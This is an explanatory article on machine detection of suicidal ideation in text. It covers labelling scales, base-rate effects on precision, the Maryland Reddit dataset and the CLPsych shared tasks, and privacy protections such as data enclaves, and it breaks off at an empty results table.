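# Detecting suicidal ideation in text when labelled data are scarce and private

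## What suicide-risk classifiers detect and why labelled text is scarce

Suicidal ideation detection is the use of software to judge, usually from something a person has written, whether that person is thinking of ending their life. *Suicidal Ideation Detection* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2019) traces the methods from hand-made keyword lists, through statistical models that counted words and scored their emotional tone, to neural networks that learn from examples which features of a text matter. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text and can write it as well as classify it, are now used too. Researchers and companies have applied these tools to forum posts, hospital notes, school accounts and helpline messages. Chatbot conversations are a newer source. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week had ChatGPT conversations with explicit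 signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Suicide-risk classifiers depend on text that somebody has read and labelled. Little such text exists, and most of it was written to a friend, a doctor or a forum of strangers.

### Ideation, plan, attempt and death

Papers in this field often use "suicide risk" to mean one of several things: thinking about suicide, planning it, attempting it or dying by it. CDC's *About Suicide Prevention* defines suicide as death from injuring oneself with the intent to die, and an attempt as harming oneself with any intent to die but surviving.

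The numbers fall steeply along that sequence. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency that runs the national survey of drug use and mental health, estimated that 13.9 million American adults (5.3%) had serious thoughts of suicide in 2025, 4.9 million made a plan and 2.3 million made an attempt. The latest count of deaths is for 2024, when 48,824 people in the United States died by suicide and an estimated 14.3 million adults seriously considered it, or nearly 300 adults for each death.

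Clinicians commonly grade ideation with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), which a team from three American universities described in *The Columbia–Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2011). In plain words, its five levels of ideation are:

1. The person wishes to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up.
2. The person thinks about ending their life, without any particular idea of how.
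3. The person has thought about how.
4. The person has some intention of acting on the thoughts.
5. The person has at least begun to work out a plan and intends to carry it out.

Behaviour has a separate subscale, which covers actual attempts, attempts that the person broke off or that something interrupted, preparations, and self-injury without a wish to die. Earlier researchers had usually placed passive thoughts, intent and behaviour on a single scale. The Columbia team separated ideation from behaviour because someone can have a history of attempts but only mild ideation today, or severe ideation and no past attempts.

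A short screening version grades risk from the answers. In *Piloting a Peer Support Program for Patients Who Screen Positive*, a "yes" to having thought about how to do it counts as moderate risk, while a "yes" to intention or a plan, or any suicidal behaviour in the past three months, counts as high risk. Some evidence supports drawing the line at intention. Among 124 adolescents in treatment after a suicide attempt, those whose ideation included intent had higher odds of another attempt during the study. The group was small and already known to be at risk, so the result transfers poorly to strangers on the internet.

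A text can show ideation that the writer expresses, a plan that the writer describes and a past attempt that the writer reports. An invented post such as "I keep hoping I just won't wake up tomorrow" is evidence only of level 1. No text can show an attempt that has not happened yet, and only an outside record, such as a death certificate, can establish a death.

Commonly used labels blur the difference between detecting what a post says and predicting what its writer will do. *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025) sorts posts into four categories: "indicator" (no explicit expression about suicide), "ideation" (explicit, with no plan), "behavior" (explicit, with a plan or self-harm) and "attempt" (the post mentions a past attempt). A model that correctly assigns "attempt" has recognised a reported past event and has not predicted a future one.

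Detection is also limited because many people at risk do not disclose suicidal thoughts. *Leveraging Reddit for Suicidal Ideation Detection* (Yeskuatov, Chua and Foo, 2022) cites a meta-analysis of 71 studies in which nearly 80% of the people outside psychiatric care who later died by suicide had not disclosed suicidal thoughts when asked. Similarly, *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) followed people who eventually posted in r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit support forum, and found that 87% had written nothing explicitly suicidal elsewhere on the site beforehand. This is partly because other mental-health forums on Reddit filter out explicit disclosures.

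### How a text classifier learns

A classifier is a model that assigns a text to a category, such as "ideation" or "no ideation". Developers today usually start from a pretrained model, which has learned the general patterns of a language by predicting missing or following words in a large body of text. They then fine-tune it on labelled examples of the task. For each example, the model outputs a probability for every category. The training program computes a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this over the whole set of examples, often several times.

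Developers keep some labelled texts out of training because a model can score well on examples it has memorised. *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling* (2026) divides its 54,412 Reddit posts in the usual way: 34,823 for training, 8,706 for choosing between versions of the model, and 10,883 for the final test. A careful split also keeps all of one writer's posts in the same set, because the model can otherwise score well by recognising a person's style.

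Developers can also skip the training and instruct an LLM to classify texts, giving it no examples (zero-shot prompting) or a handful (few-shot prompting). This avoids the need for a labelled training set, but *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues, 2026) warns that general-purpose LLMs can fail to recognise suicidal ideation in the way people naturally write about it. Developers still need labelled texts to test whether a given model fails in this way.

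A label can apply to a post or to a person. A post-level label describes one piece of writing. Annotators for *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test set for mental-health crises, label only what the poster reports about their own life, so a worried message about a friend gets no label. A person-level label describes someone's state based on everything they wrote, and studies often join all of a person's posts into one long document. Of the 26 Reddit studies that Yeskuatov and colleagues reviewed, 18 classified people and 8 classified posts. Labelling people requires far more reading. For one dataset of 500 Reddit users, psychiatrists had to read 15,755 posts, about 31 per person. Annotators who label people must also decide how much weight to give an alarming message from months ago if the thirty since then were ordinary.

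### Counting right and wrong alarms

Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the classifier finds. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of the cases it flags that are true cases. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is low whenever either is low. With several categories, researchers often report macro F1, the unweighted average of the categories' F1 scores, so that a rare category counts as much as a common one.

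The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that set off an alarm. It is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which can be very different. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen true case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a service scans 1,000,000 messages, 1 in 1,000 of which expresses suicidal ideation, using a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. The classifier finds 900 of the 1,000 messages with ideation but also flags 49,950 of the others. Its precision is therefore under 2% (900 of 50,850 alarms), and a person spending one minute on each alarm would need about 850 hours to check them all.

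The classifier's accuracy, the share of all messages that it sorts correctly, is 95%. A program that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%.

The table keeps the same classifier and changes only the base rate, that is, how common ideation is among the messages.

| Messages with ideation | Right alarms per million | Wrong alarms per million | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 25,000 | 94.7% |
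| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

Many researchers test on balanced sets like the one in the first row. One Reddit dataset in the review by Yeskuatov and colleagues has 116,037 posts from r/SuicideWatch and the same number from a forum for teenagers. Precision measured on such a set is almost no guide to the alarms an operator would get in a live service.

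Recall divided by the false-alarm rate is the positive likelihood ratio, the factor by which an alarm multiplies the odds of ideation. Here it is 90 ÷ 5 = 18, so odds of 1 to 999 become 18 to 999, and most alarms are still false. For half the alarms to be right at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

### Predicting attempts and deaths

Low base rates are an even bigger problem for models that predict suicide itself. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 suicides and episodes of self-harm. It included only studies whose outcome was suicide or hospital-treated self-harm, and excluded those that measured only ideation. Most of the models used health records, insurance claims and national registries.

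| Outcome and study design | AUC | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 5% | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 5% | 17% |
| Either, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 7% | 9% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 9% | 16% |

A cohort study follows a whole group over time and records who comes to harm. A case-control study starts from people who came to harm and picks others for comparison, often in equal numbers, which makes the model look better than it would in practice, much as a balanced test set does. In the cohort studies, the models put more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide in the low-risk group. The precision figures assume that 0.7% of people die by suicide within a year and 2.1% harm themselves, rates typical of patients in these studies. In the general population, where Spittal and colleagues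 assume a yearly suicide rate of 0.01%, one in a thousand people flagged by a model with a likelihood ratio of 10 would die by suicide within a year.

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms do no better than the old paper risk scales and are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They would rather offer every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm a proper assessment of their needs. Only three of the 53 underlying studies were at low risk of bias.

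Some evidence supports using risk models to target help. In one large study, the 5% of patients whom the model ranked highest accounted for 48% of the suicides in the following 90 days. A cost simulation found that, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, follow-up contact could be cost-effective with a recall of 17%, and a course of cognitive behavioural therapy with a recall of 36%. The pooled models exceed both recall levels. Spittal and colleagues answer that such a strict threshold sends most of the help to people who did not need it and withholds it from most of those who did. Much of the dispute depends on whether help has to be rationed, since ranking patients adds little if a clinic can offer the cheaper intervention to everyone.

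Detecting ideation in a text is easier than predicting an attempt, for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the model. The text itself contains the evidence of ideation, whereas an attempt depends on events that have not happened yet, such as a quarrel, a relapse, a friend's call or successful treatment. Ideation is also far more common, and a detector only has to agree with the people who labelled the text. Yeskuatov and colleagues point out that nobody knows which Reddit users went on to attempt suicide, so models trained on their posts detect ideation and should not be treated as predictors of attempts.

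### Why labels are scarce

The text itself is plentiful. In one dataset of 508,398 Reddit posts, the researchers labelled 785, or 0.15%.

Labelled text is scarce, most obviously because labelling takes experts' time. For *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a single psychiatrist labelled all 516 posts, and two colleagues from his department checked how far other clinicians would agree. Some teams use crowdworkers, who are cheaper but tend to see ideation where clinicians do not. For *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media*, one computer science lecturer and four undergraduates labelled 2,499 posts using criteria that psychologists had validated.

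The reading is also hard on annotators. *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants* (2025) used official narratives of suicide deaths, and its researchers took special precautions for the annotators' well-being. Ethics boards increasingly treat annotators as people whom a study may harm. *Directed Social Regard* (2026) concerns hostile political and online writing rather than suicide, but its researchers still obtained separate ethics approvals for the labelling, and each of the four annotators signed a consent form.

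Some categories are also rare, even in posts from a suicide-support forum. In *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA* (2026), all 1,635 labelled posts come from r/SuicideWatch, but only 114 (7%) are labelled "attempt". One of the 24 contributing factors that the annotators marked has just 8 examples, too few for a model to learn much from or to test it reliably.

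Ambiguity also takes up the experts' time, because people joke, quote lyrics, exaggerate and hint. *CRADLE Bench* flagged 131 of its 600 test items because the human labels differed from the outputs of two LLMs, and a psychologist then had to rule on each one. Clear material and clear rules help. Three annotators of the death narratives reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but those narratives are factual accounts by officials, unlike a stranger's post.

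The usual way around these problems is to use proxy labels, which rely on a convenient sign instead of a clinical judgement. *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling* labels each of its 54,412 posts with the condition of the forum it came from. Proxy labels are free and scale to any size, and their defenders can add that moderators keep r/SuicideWatch on topic. But *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) cites evidence that forum membership and self-declared diagnoses have poor external validity, meaning they match clinical assessment badly.

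The r/SuicideWatch posts in the QLoRA study give a rough idea of how often labelling by forum is wrong. Annotators put 611 of the 1,635 posts (37%) in the "indicator" category. If that category has its usual meaning, more than a third of the posts contain no explicit suicidal expression, but labelling by forum would have marked them all as suicidal. A model trained to distinguish r/SuicideWatch posts from posts on a teenagers' forum may also learn little more than the difference in topic between the two forums.

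### Why the text is sensitive

A message about suicide can seriously harm its writer if it reaches the wrong reader. Fear of stigma keeps many people from telling anyone in person, which is much of the reason they write anonymously online. But personal details in their usernames and posts can identify them. A life insurer may charge more or refuse cover because of a record of suicidal thoughts. An alert to the emergency services can bring police to the door and, in many countries, lead to detention in hospital against the person's will. At 2% precision, most of the people exposed to these risks would have expressed no suicidal ideation.

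In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation counts information about mental health as "data concerning health". Article 9 forbids processing such data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care, or scientific research under legal safeguards. Another exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, which may include an open forum post. It is much less clear that this exception covers a classifier's inference about the post's author.

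The United States has no general equivalent. Its federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle records for them. HIPAA covers a sentence in a hospital note but normally not the same sentence on a forum or in a chatbot window, where consumer-protection law and various state statutes apply instead. Researchers can therefore copy forum posts with little legal trouble, but they never learn what became of the writers. Hospital notes do record what happened to patients, but those notes stay inside hospitals.

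## The University of Maryland Reddit dataset: labels from experts and crowdworkers

By 2018 researchers had been collecting posts from r/SuicideWatch for years, but apparently nobody had published evidence that clinicians reading such posts would agree on who was at risk. Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018), in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, tested this at the University of Maryland. They also paid crowdworkers to label the same people, so their data measure how much accuracy a project loses by replacing clinicians with cheaper readers.

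### How the team built it

The team started from an archive of public Reddit posts up to August 2015. They kept everyone who had posted in r/SuicideWatch and had at least ten posts across Reddit, which left 11,129 people with 1,556,194 posts between them. They then randomly selected 1,097 of these people for labelling. Posting in the forum only made someone a candidate, and a reader still had to judge that person's risk.

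Readers saw a person's r/SuicideWatch posts in order, at most five at a time, and chose one of four levels:

- **No risk:** the reader sees no evidence that the person is at risk.
- **Low risk:** some factors could suggest risk, but the reader doubts there is much.
- **Moderate risk:** the person might genuinely attempt suicide.
- **Severe risk:** the reader believes the person is at high risk of an attempt in the near future.

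These levels are forecasts, whereas the C-SSRS levels grade what a person reports. The detailed version of the instructions listed four types of evidence: thoughts (including the feeling of being a burden), feelings such as hopelessness or agitation, logistics such as access to means, and context such as past attempts or isolation.

Annotators could not lower a person's rating. If someone wrote on Monday that they meant to die that night, and on Friday that they felt better, the label stayed at severe. The rule is cautious, but it means the label records a person's worst moment, and people who post more often have more chances to be rated at high risk. People the clinicians rated at severe risk had about two posts each in the forum, compared with about one for people rated at no risk.

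Four volunteer specialists in suicide risk, among them a prevention coordinator for US veterans and an emergency psychiatry clinician, each labelled the same 245 people. Two had the detailed instructions and two had only the four definitions. The crowdworkers, hired through the platform CrowdFlower, all had the detailed instructions and first had to pass a test of seven clear cases. They lost interest after 934 people. After the team dropped every batch with fewer than three readers, 865 people had crowd labels, including the 245 the specialists had labelled. The version now in circulation has 245 people with expert labels and another 621 with crowd labels only.

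### How far the readers agreed

Raw agreement is a misleading measure when one category dominates. If two people each call 95% of posts harmless, entirely at random, they will agree on about 90% of them (0.95² + 0.05²) without having read a word. Krippendorff's alpha, the statistic that Shing and colleagues used, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

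The expected disagreement comes from shuffling the labels the readers gave. If readers disagree on 12% of comparisons and shuffled labels would disagree on 60%, alpha is 1 − 0.12/0.60, or 0.8, which is the conventional threshold for reliable labels. Kappa, which many other papers report, makes a similar correction for chance.

Agreement averaged 0.81 among the clinicians and 0.55 among the crowdworkers. It was 0.84 between the two clinicians who had detailed instructions and 0.77 between the two who did not. Shing and colleagues credit the instructions for this difference. They may be right, but with two people in each group, the difference could just as well come from the individuals.

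High agreement does not make a label correct, since four people with similar training can make the same mistake. Shing and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outcomes against which to check the clinicians' judgements. They argue that a model that imitates clinicians well would still be useful, because much of psychiatric diagnosis consists of recognising patterns. But clinicians predict suicide badly. Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues (2019) built a competition on the same data, and their paper, *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task*, begins by citing a review of more than 300 studies that found prediction had not improved in 50 years.

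### What the crowdworkers got wrong

The table shows how crowdworkers labelled the 245 people whose posts the clinicians had also read. To get one clinical label per person, the team used a statistical model that estimates how reliable each clinician is and weights their votes accordingly.

| Clinicians' label | Crowd: none | Crowd: low | Crowd: moderate | Crowd: severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
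| None | 29 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 36 |
| Low | 11 | 13 | 20 | 6 | 50 |
| Moderate | 6 | 11 | 47 | 51 | 115 |
| Severe | 1 | 1 | 8 | 34 | 44 |

The crowdworkers' ratings matched the clinicians' for 123 of 245 people. They were too high for 84 people and too low for 38. The crowdworkers rated 96 people at severe risk and the clinicians 44, with only 34 rated so by both.

The clinicians saw no evidence of risk in 36 of the 245 people (15%) and little in another 50, which gives a second rough estimate of how often labelling by forum is wrong.

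Shing and colleagues think false alarms are probably better than missed cases when the purpose is to flag people for a closer look, and the crowd rated only 2 of the 44 severe cases as low or no risk. But Zirikly and colleagues argue for graded labels because a yes-or-no detector would flag far more people than clinicians could see. A service that can't see everyone it flags mostly needs to tell severe risk from moderate, which is where the crowd did worst.

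A model trained on crowd labels learns the same bias. If crowdworkers regularly call moderate cases severe, the model will too, because it is trained to match their labels. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, but a consistent bias does not. Shing and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a standard pre-neural classifier, on the 620 people who had only crowd labels and tested it on the clinicians' labels. Its macro F1 was 0.46. The crowd's own labels scored 0.50 on the same test, so the model had little room to improve by matching them more closely.

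The lean also affects studies that never mention crowdworkers. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of Suicide Ideation Detection using Deep Learning* (2022), which gave each person's label to all of that person's posts, found more than half of the Maryland posts marked severe and attributed this to the forum they came from. *Cheap Ways of Extracting Clinical Markers from Texts* (2024) reports a figure of 28% for the clinicians' set. Both sets come from the same forum, so much of the difference probably comes from who did the labelling.

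### The 2019 competition

CLPsych, a workshop for computational linguists and clinical psychologists, ran its 2019 competition on the 621 people with crowd labels. Fifteen teams entered. The teams judged each person's suicide risk from the person's r/SuicideWatch posts in task A, from everything the person had written on Reddit in task B, and from everything except the r/SuicideWatch posts in task C.

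The best official macro F1 scores were 0.48 on task A, 0.46 on task B and 0.27 on task C. The extra posts in task B, more than 130 a person on average, did not raise the top score. Five of the twelve systems in task A identified none of the low-risk people correctly, though the test set had only 13. Some false alarms came from people asking how to help a friend or relative.

Zirikly and colleagues also scored the systems on two simpler distinctions, any risk against none and "urgent" (moderate or severe) risk against the rest, and they describe the results as strong. The winner of task A had an F1 of 0.92 on the first distinction and 0.78 on the second. But 80 of the 125 people in the test set were urgent by the crowd's labels, so a program that called everyone severe would have scored the same 0.78 on the second distinction, and 0.85 on the first. The best system on the urgent distinction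 reached 0.86.

The organisers used crowd labels for both training and testing, to avoid a mismatch between the two sets and because new crowd labels would be easier to collect if the task were repeated. As a result, systems earned credit for reproducing the crowd's mistakes. Most systems classified moderate cases as severe even when judged against the crowd labels, and the crowd already rated risk higher than the clinicians did. The University of Maryland's *UMD Reddit Suicidality Dataset* page now recommends the expert labels for final testing.

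Most entries behind these scores combined word counts and emotion dictionaries with small neural networks, and pretrained models such as BERT had only just arrived. *RSD-15K* (Zheng, Tao and Zhou, 2025) compared older and newer methods on 14,613 newly labelled r/SuicideWatch posts. A decision-tree method scored a macro F1 of 0.25, while DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, scored 0.77 in one table and 0.70 in another. These scores can't be compared with the 0.48 because the labels differ from Maryland's, but the gap between methods on the same posts is large. Researchers have since tested LLMs on the Maryland posts, beginning with *ChatGPT for Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media* (2023), and used the posts to test classifiers trained on synthetic posts. In other work, they have used LLMs to do some of the labelling. The 2024 CLPsych competition reused data from 125 of the expert-labelled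 people and required systems to find the passages that support a rating and to write a summary.

### The psychiatrists' alternative

The other widely used Reddit dataset of this period relied on psychiatrists for all its labels. In *Characterization of time-variant and time-invariant assessment of suicidality on Reddit* (Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues, 2021), four practising psychiatrists labelled the 500 people mentioned earlier, reading about 31 posts for each, whereas Maryland's clinicians had read one or two. The labelling scheme combined the C-SSRS categories of ideation, behaviour and attempt with two added for the forum. "Supportive" is for people who post to help others, often by recounting their own past suicidal thoughts. "Indicator" is for people who mention risk factors such as a divorce or a bereavement without any wish to harm themselves.

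Agreement was 0.79 between pairs of psychiatrists and 0.69 among all four. This was lower than at Maryland, but the psychiatrists had more categories and far more text to weigh. When the team later labelled individual posts, agreement among the four rose to 0.76. By then they had dropped the 52 "indicator" people because the annotators disagreed about them so often, which made the data cleaner but less representative of the forum.

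The post-level labels allowed a test of how much the order of posts matters. A model that read posts one at a time in order was better at recognising ideation and supportive people, while one that read them all as a single block was better at recognising behaviour and attempts. Neither did well on all the categories, and 448 people is a small sample for deciding between them. The amount of text per person is also uneven, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2024) left the dataset out because some people had one post and others more than 100.

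### Who can get the data

Anyone who wants the Maryland data must apply in writing, with proof that an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that vets research on people, has approved the project. For a graduate student, a supervisor's approval is not enough. Three members of a five-person committee, which the university set up with the American Association of Suicidology, review each request. They check, among other things, that the applicant will protect the data and will not link them to other sites in a way that could expose the writers. The data are then released only with a signed agreement, according to *Quantifying the Suicidal Tendency on Social Media* (2021). Teams in the 2019 competition also had to submit a data management plan and confirm that every member had read a 2017 paper on ethical protocols for social media research.

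The Maryland team replaced usernames with numbers and used software to replace names, email addresses and links in the posts with placeholders. Zirikly and colleagues informally checked 200 posts and found no identifying details left. But each record keeps its timestamp and the name of its forum, and the original archive is public, so a dishonest recipient could probably match posts to usernames. The users' privacy therefore depends largely on recipients keeping their word.

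The psychiatrists' dataset is available to download without such restrictions from Zenodo (2021), a public research archive. It includes the posts and labels of all 500 people, with usernames removed.

### Why public posts are still sensitive

The University of Maryland's IRB ruled that the research did not need consent because the posts were public and anonymous. This is the usual ruling in the United States, but it does not account for several things that the people who wrote the posts might care about.

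A quotation can be traced to its author. Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018), in *Don't quote me*, examined 112 health papers that had analysed Twitter posts, 81 of which quoted at least one tweet. For 68 of those 81, they found the author of at least one quoted tweet by searching for its words. Only one of the 112 papers reported consent to publish identifying details.

Someone who posts in a crisis may also regret it and delete the post the next morning, but they cannot remove it from a journal article or another university's server. A person who wrote to a forum of strangers for support did not agree to have a clinician, let alone a crowdworker, grade their suicide risk.

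Paraphrasing posts defeats a simple search, but it is no longer enough to protect the people who wrote them, because an LLM can work from the facts in the posts rather than their wording. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and gave an LLM agent with web search a summary of what each had written. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%) and got 25 wrong, at a cost of $1 to $4 a person. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, it identified 25% to 52%. These people had not been hiding, so someone using a throwaway account would be harder to find. Still, Zheng and colleagues go too far when they write that nobody can re-identify the people in their data once usernames and post identifiers are removed. People with long posting histories are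 the most exposed, and the Maryland dataset holds about 140 posts a person.

In response, researchers have settled on fairly consistent rules. They alter or invent any example post they print, as Gaur and colleagues and Zirikly and colleagues did. Recipients of a dataset promise not to contact the writers, try to identify them or pass the data on. Ayers and colleagues would also have papers report only aggregate findings and journals refuse any paper that could reveal a participant, unless the science requires it and the person has consented.

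The newest Maryland posts dated from 2015 and the paper came out in 2018, so a message to a writer would have come years late and told a stranger that researchers had been reading their posts. These facts help justify the no-contact rule, which can look callous for a dataset about suicide.

A more serious objection is that these rules make research harder to check. Readers cannot verify a paraphrased example or judge whether a label was reasonable. Researchers without access to an ethics board cannot apply for the Maryland data at all, and either the lead investigator or the association can end the arrangement at any time. Because deletions must be honoured, two teams that download the same set of posts a year apart will have different test sets. The 2019 competition partly answered the objection, since fifteen teams worked on identical data under identical conditions without anybody publishing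 a post. That is enough for most purposes, because checking a classifier's score requires access to the posts but not their publication. It does not help an outsider who suspects that the labels are wrong. Zirikly and colleagues were already planning a different arrangement, in which researchers would work on the data where they were stored and not take copies.

### Protecting the people who read the posts

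The ethics section of the Maryland paper covers the people who wrote the posts but not the crowdworkers who read them. When crowdworkers quit before finishing, Shing and colleagues guessed that too few paid tasks were left to justify learning the instructions. They do not discuss whether the posts themselves put some workers off.

Some later projects have documented how they protected their annotators. Qiu, Ma and Lan (2024), in *PsyGUARD*, had three final-year psychology students label 14,800 Chinese texts, most of them messages from counselling conversations. Professional counsellors interviewed each student beforehand to confirm that they were well enough for the work, spoke to them briefly after each small batch, and held a longer interview at the end. The students earned 300 yuan a day, compared with a local average of 250. Qiu and colleagues report no results from the interviews, so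 it is hard to say how much distress the interviews detected or prevented.

The same project shows that careful preparation can make up for some lack of clinical experience. In three trial batches, the students' kappa was between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the alpha for Maryland's crowdworkers. The team discussed the disagreements with the students and rewrote the categories, after which kappa stayed above 0.7. Any batch below 0.6 went back to the students, which protected quality but meant they had to go through the same messages again.

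Each annotator labelled nearly 600 messages a day, but the messages averaged 30 characters and more than 70% had nothing to do with suicide, self-harm or aggression. Zheng and colleagues assigned each of their three annotators 500 Reddit posts a day, all from r/SuicideWatch, which leaves less than a minute a post in an eight-hour day. They call the schedule "relaxed and stable" and describe their accuracy checks at length, but mention no support for the annotators.

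## The 2021 CLPsych shared task: donated tweets in a locked computing environment

The Maryland labels record what readers thought of a person's posts, and the posters' privacy depends on recipients of the data keeping their word. The 2021 CLPsych shared task, a research competition, tried to improve on both points. Its organisers used tweets from people who had reported the dates of real suicide attempts, and they had researchers work on the data in a secure environment instead of sending out copies. MacAvaney, Mittu and colleagues (2021), in *Community-level Research on Suicidality Prediction in a Secure Environment*, believe it was the first shared task to handle sensitive mental-health data this way.

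### Donating posts for research

The tweets came from OurDataHelps.org, a site that the US company Qntfy launched in 2016. Volunteers linked their social media accounts and filled in a questionnaire about their age, gender and mental health, including the number and dates of any suicide attempts. The Mighty (2016), a health website, reported that this took less than five minutes. Glen Coppersmith, Qntfy's founder, compared donating data to donating organs. People who had never attempted suicide could also donate, and relatives could donate on behalf of someone who had died.

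Donors both consent to the research and supply the label. Consent is weaker when a relative gives it on behalf of someone who has died, because that person may have hidden their posts or state of mind from the relative. Qntfy collected only posts that were public or visible to friends and family, and excluded private messages.

Qntfy first used the donations in its own models. Coppersmith, Leary and colleagues (2018), in *Natural Language Processing of Social Media as Screening for Suicide Risk*, combined 186 donors who had attempted suicide with Twitter users who had publicly mentioned the date of an attempt, for a total of 418 people with a known date and posts from the six months before it. They matched each person with a control of the same gender and about the same age who had no known attempt. A neural network estimated the probability that a person was at risk from each of their posts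 separately, and the team combined these estimates into one score per person.

The AUC was 0.89 with posts from the last 30 days before the attempt and 0.93 with six months of posts. Posts from three to six months before an attempt worked about as well as posts from the final three months. Coppersmith and colleagues conclude that the model picks out people at long-term risk rather than people approaching a crisis.

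They also worked out what this would mean for screening. Among 1,000 people of whom 60 will attempt suicide, a model with 84% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate would flag 144 people, 35% of them correctly. The assumed 6% rate is high, since the SAMHSA survey implies that about 0.9% of American adults attempt suicide in a year. At that rate, only about 7% of the people flagged would be flagged correctly.

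The AUC may overstate how well the model detects suicide risk. Most of the people with attempts came from the public statements, and their controls came from a random sample of Twitter. Someone who tweets openly about a past attempt probably writes more about mental health than a random user does, so the model may have partly learned to recognise people who are open about their mental health.

### How the enclave worked

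A data enclave is a closed computing environment in which researchers can analyse data but not take them out. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, has run one since 2006, mostly for government agencies and other holders of confidential records. With the University of Maryland it built a version for mental-health text. The shared task went through these steps:

1. Qntfy signed a single agreement with NORC, and the University of Maryland's ethics board approved the plan for sharing the data. Otherwise Qntfy would have had to come to terms with every team.
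2. Each team signed a data use agreement with NORC, which then issued accounts and passwords.
3. Team members logged in through a web browser to a virtual desktop. From there they could run programs on rented Amazon computers, and Amazon gave each team up to $2,250 of computing credit.
4. Neither the desktop nor the computers had internet access. Team members could not copy, paste, print or take screenshots of anything to use outside.
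5. Anyone who wanted to bring in code, a dictionary or a pretrained model had to file a request, and NORC's staff checked the material for viruses and for code that might let somebody in.
6. Anyone who wanted to take something out, including results, had to file another request, and staff checked that it disclosed nothing about the donors.

NORC loaded more than 4,000 software packages beforehand to cut down on requests. The organisers also gave out a harmless practice dataset so that teams could fix their programs before they logged in. As a proxy label, it used whether a person had tweeted with a hashtag such as #depression.

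NORC's security model draws on the Five Safes, a framework for deciding who may use confidential data and how. It covers whether the project is an appropriate use (safe projects), whether the researchers are trustworthy and trained (safe people), whether the place of work prevents leaks (safe settings), how much the data could reveal (safe data) and whether the published results could identify anyone (safe outputs). With five protections, no single one needs to be perfect. Qntfy's de-identified tweets still contained people's original words, which a search engine could trace, but researchers had no search engine inside the enclave. Someone could still retype a tweet on their own phone, so each team also had to promise not to try to identify anyone.

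CLPsych also put a copy of the older Maryland dataset in the enclave, where teams could use it without approval from their own ethics boards.

### How 1,613 people became 97

The starting dataset covered 3,631 people, of whom 1,613 had attempted suicide and some may have died. Most of them were no longer in the dataset by the time any team saw it.

| People with a suicide attempt | Number |
|---|---|
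| In the starting dataset | 1,613 |
| With Twitter data, gender, date of birth, a dated attempt and earlier tweets | 250 |
| Who tweeted in the six months before the attempt | 97 |
| Who tweeted in the 30 days before the attempt | 68 |

Many donors gave no date for the attempt or donated something other than tweets. The last two rows matter more for detection. Of the 250 people whose records were complete enough to use, 153 (61%) had no tweets in the six months before the attempt, and 182 (73%) had none in the final month. Even a perfect classifier would have had no tweets from these periods to analyse for most of them.

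The organisers matched each remaining person with a donor who had never attempted suicide, was of the same gender, was within five years of the same age and had the closest available number of tweets. The control's tweets came from the same weeks, so that a model could not tell the groups apart by the news they were discussing. These controls are better than those of 2018 in one way, because they too had cared enough about suicide prevention to donate their data.

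The groups are still far from typical of people at risk. About 87% of the people in both subtasks were women and most were under 30, while men account for nearly four in five suicide deaths in the United States.

### Results on 22 and 30 people

One subtask used the 30 days of tweets before the attempt, about 24 tweets a person, and the other used six months, about 102 a person. The organisers set aside 15% of the people for testing, which gave 22 test cases for the 30-day subtask and 30 for the six-month one, half of them controls.

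The organisers also supplied a simple baseline for teams to beat, a logistic regression that gives every word and pair of words a learned weight, adds up the weights for everything a person wrote and converts the total to a probability. It first discards very common words, using a standard software list that includes "I", "alone" and "never".

The table compares the baseline with the highest-F1 submission in each subtask and with a program that flags everyone.

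| Tweets used | System | Attempts found | False alarms | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
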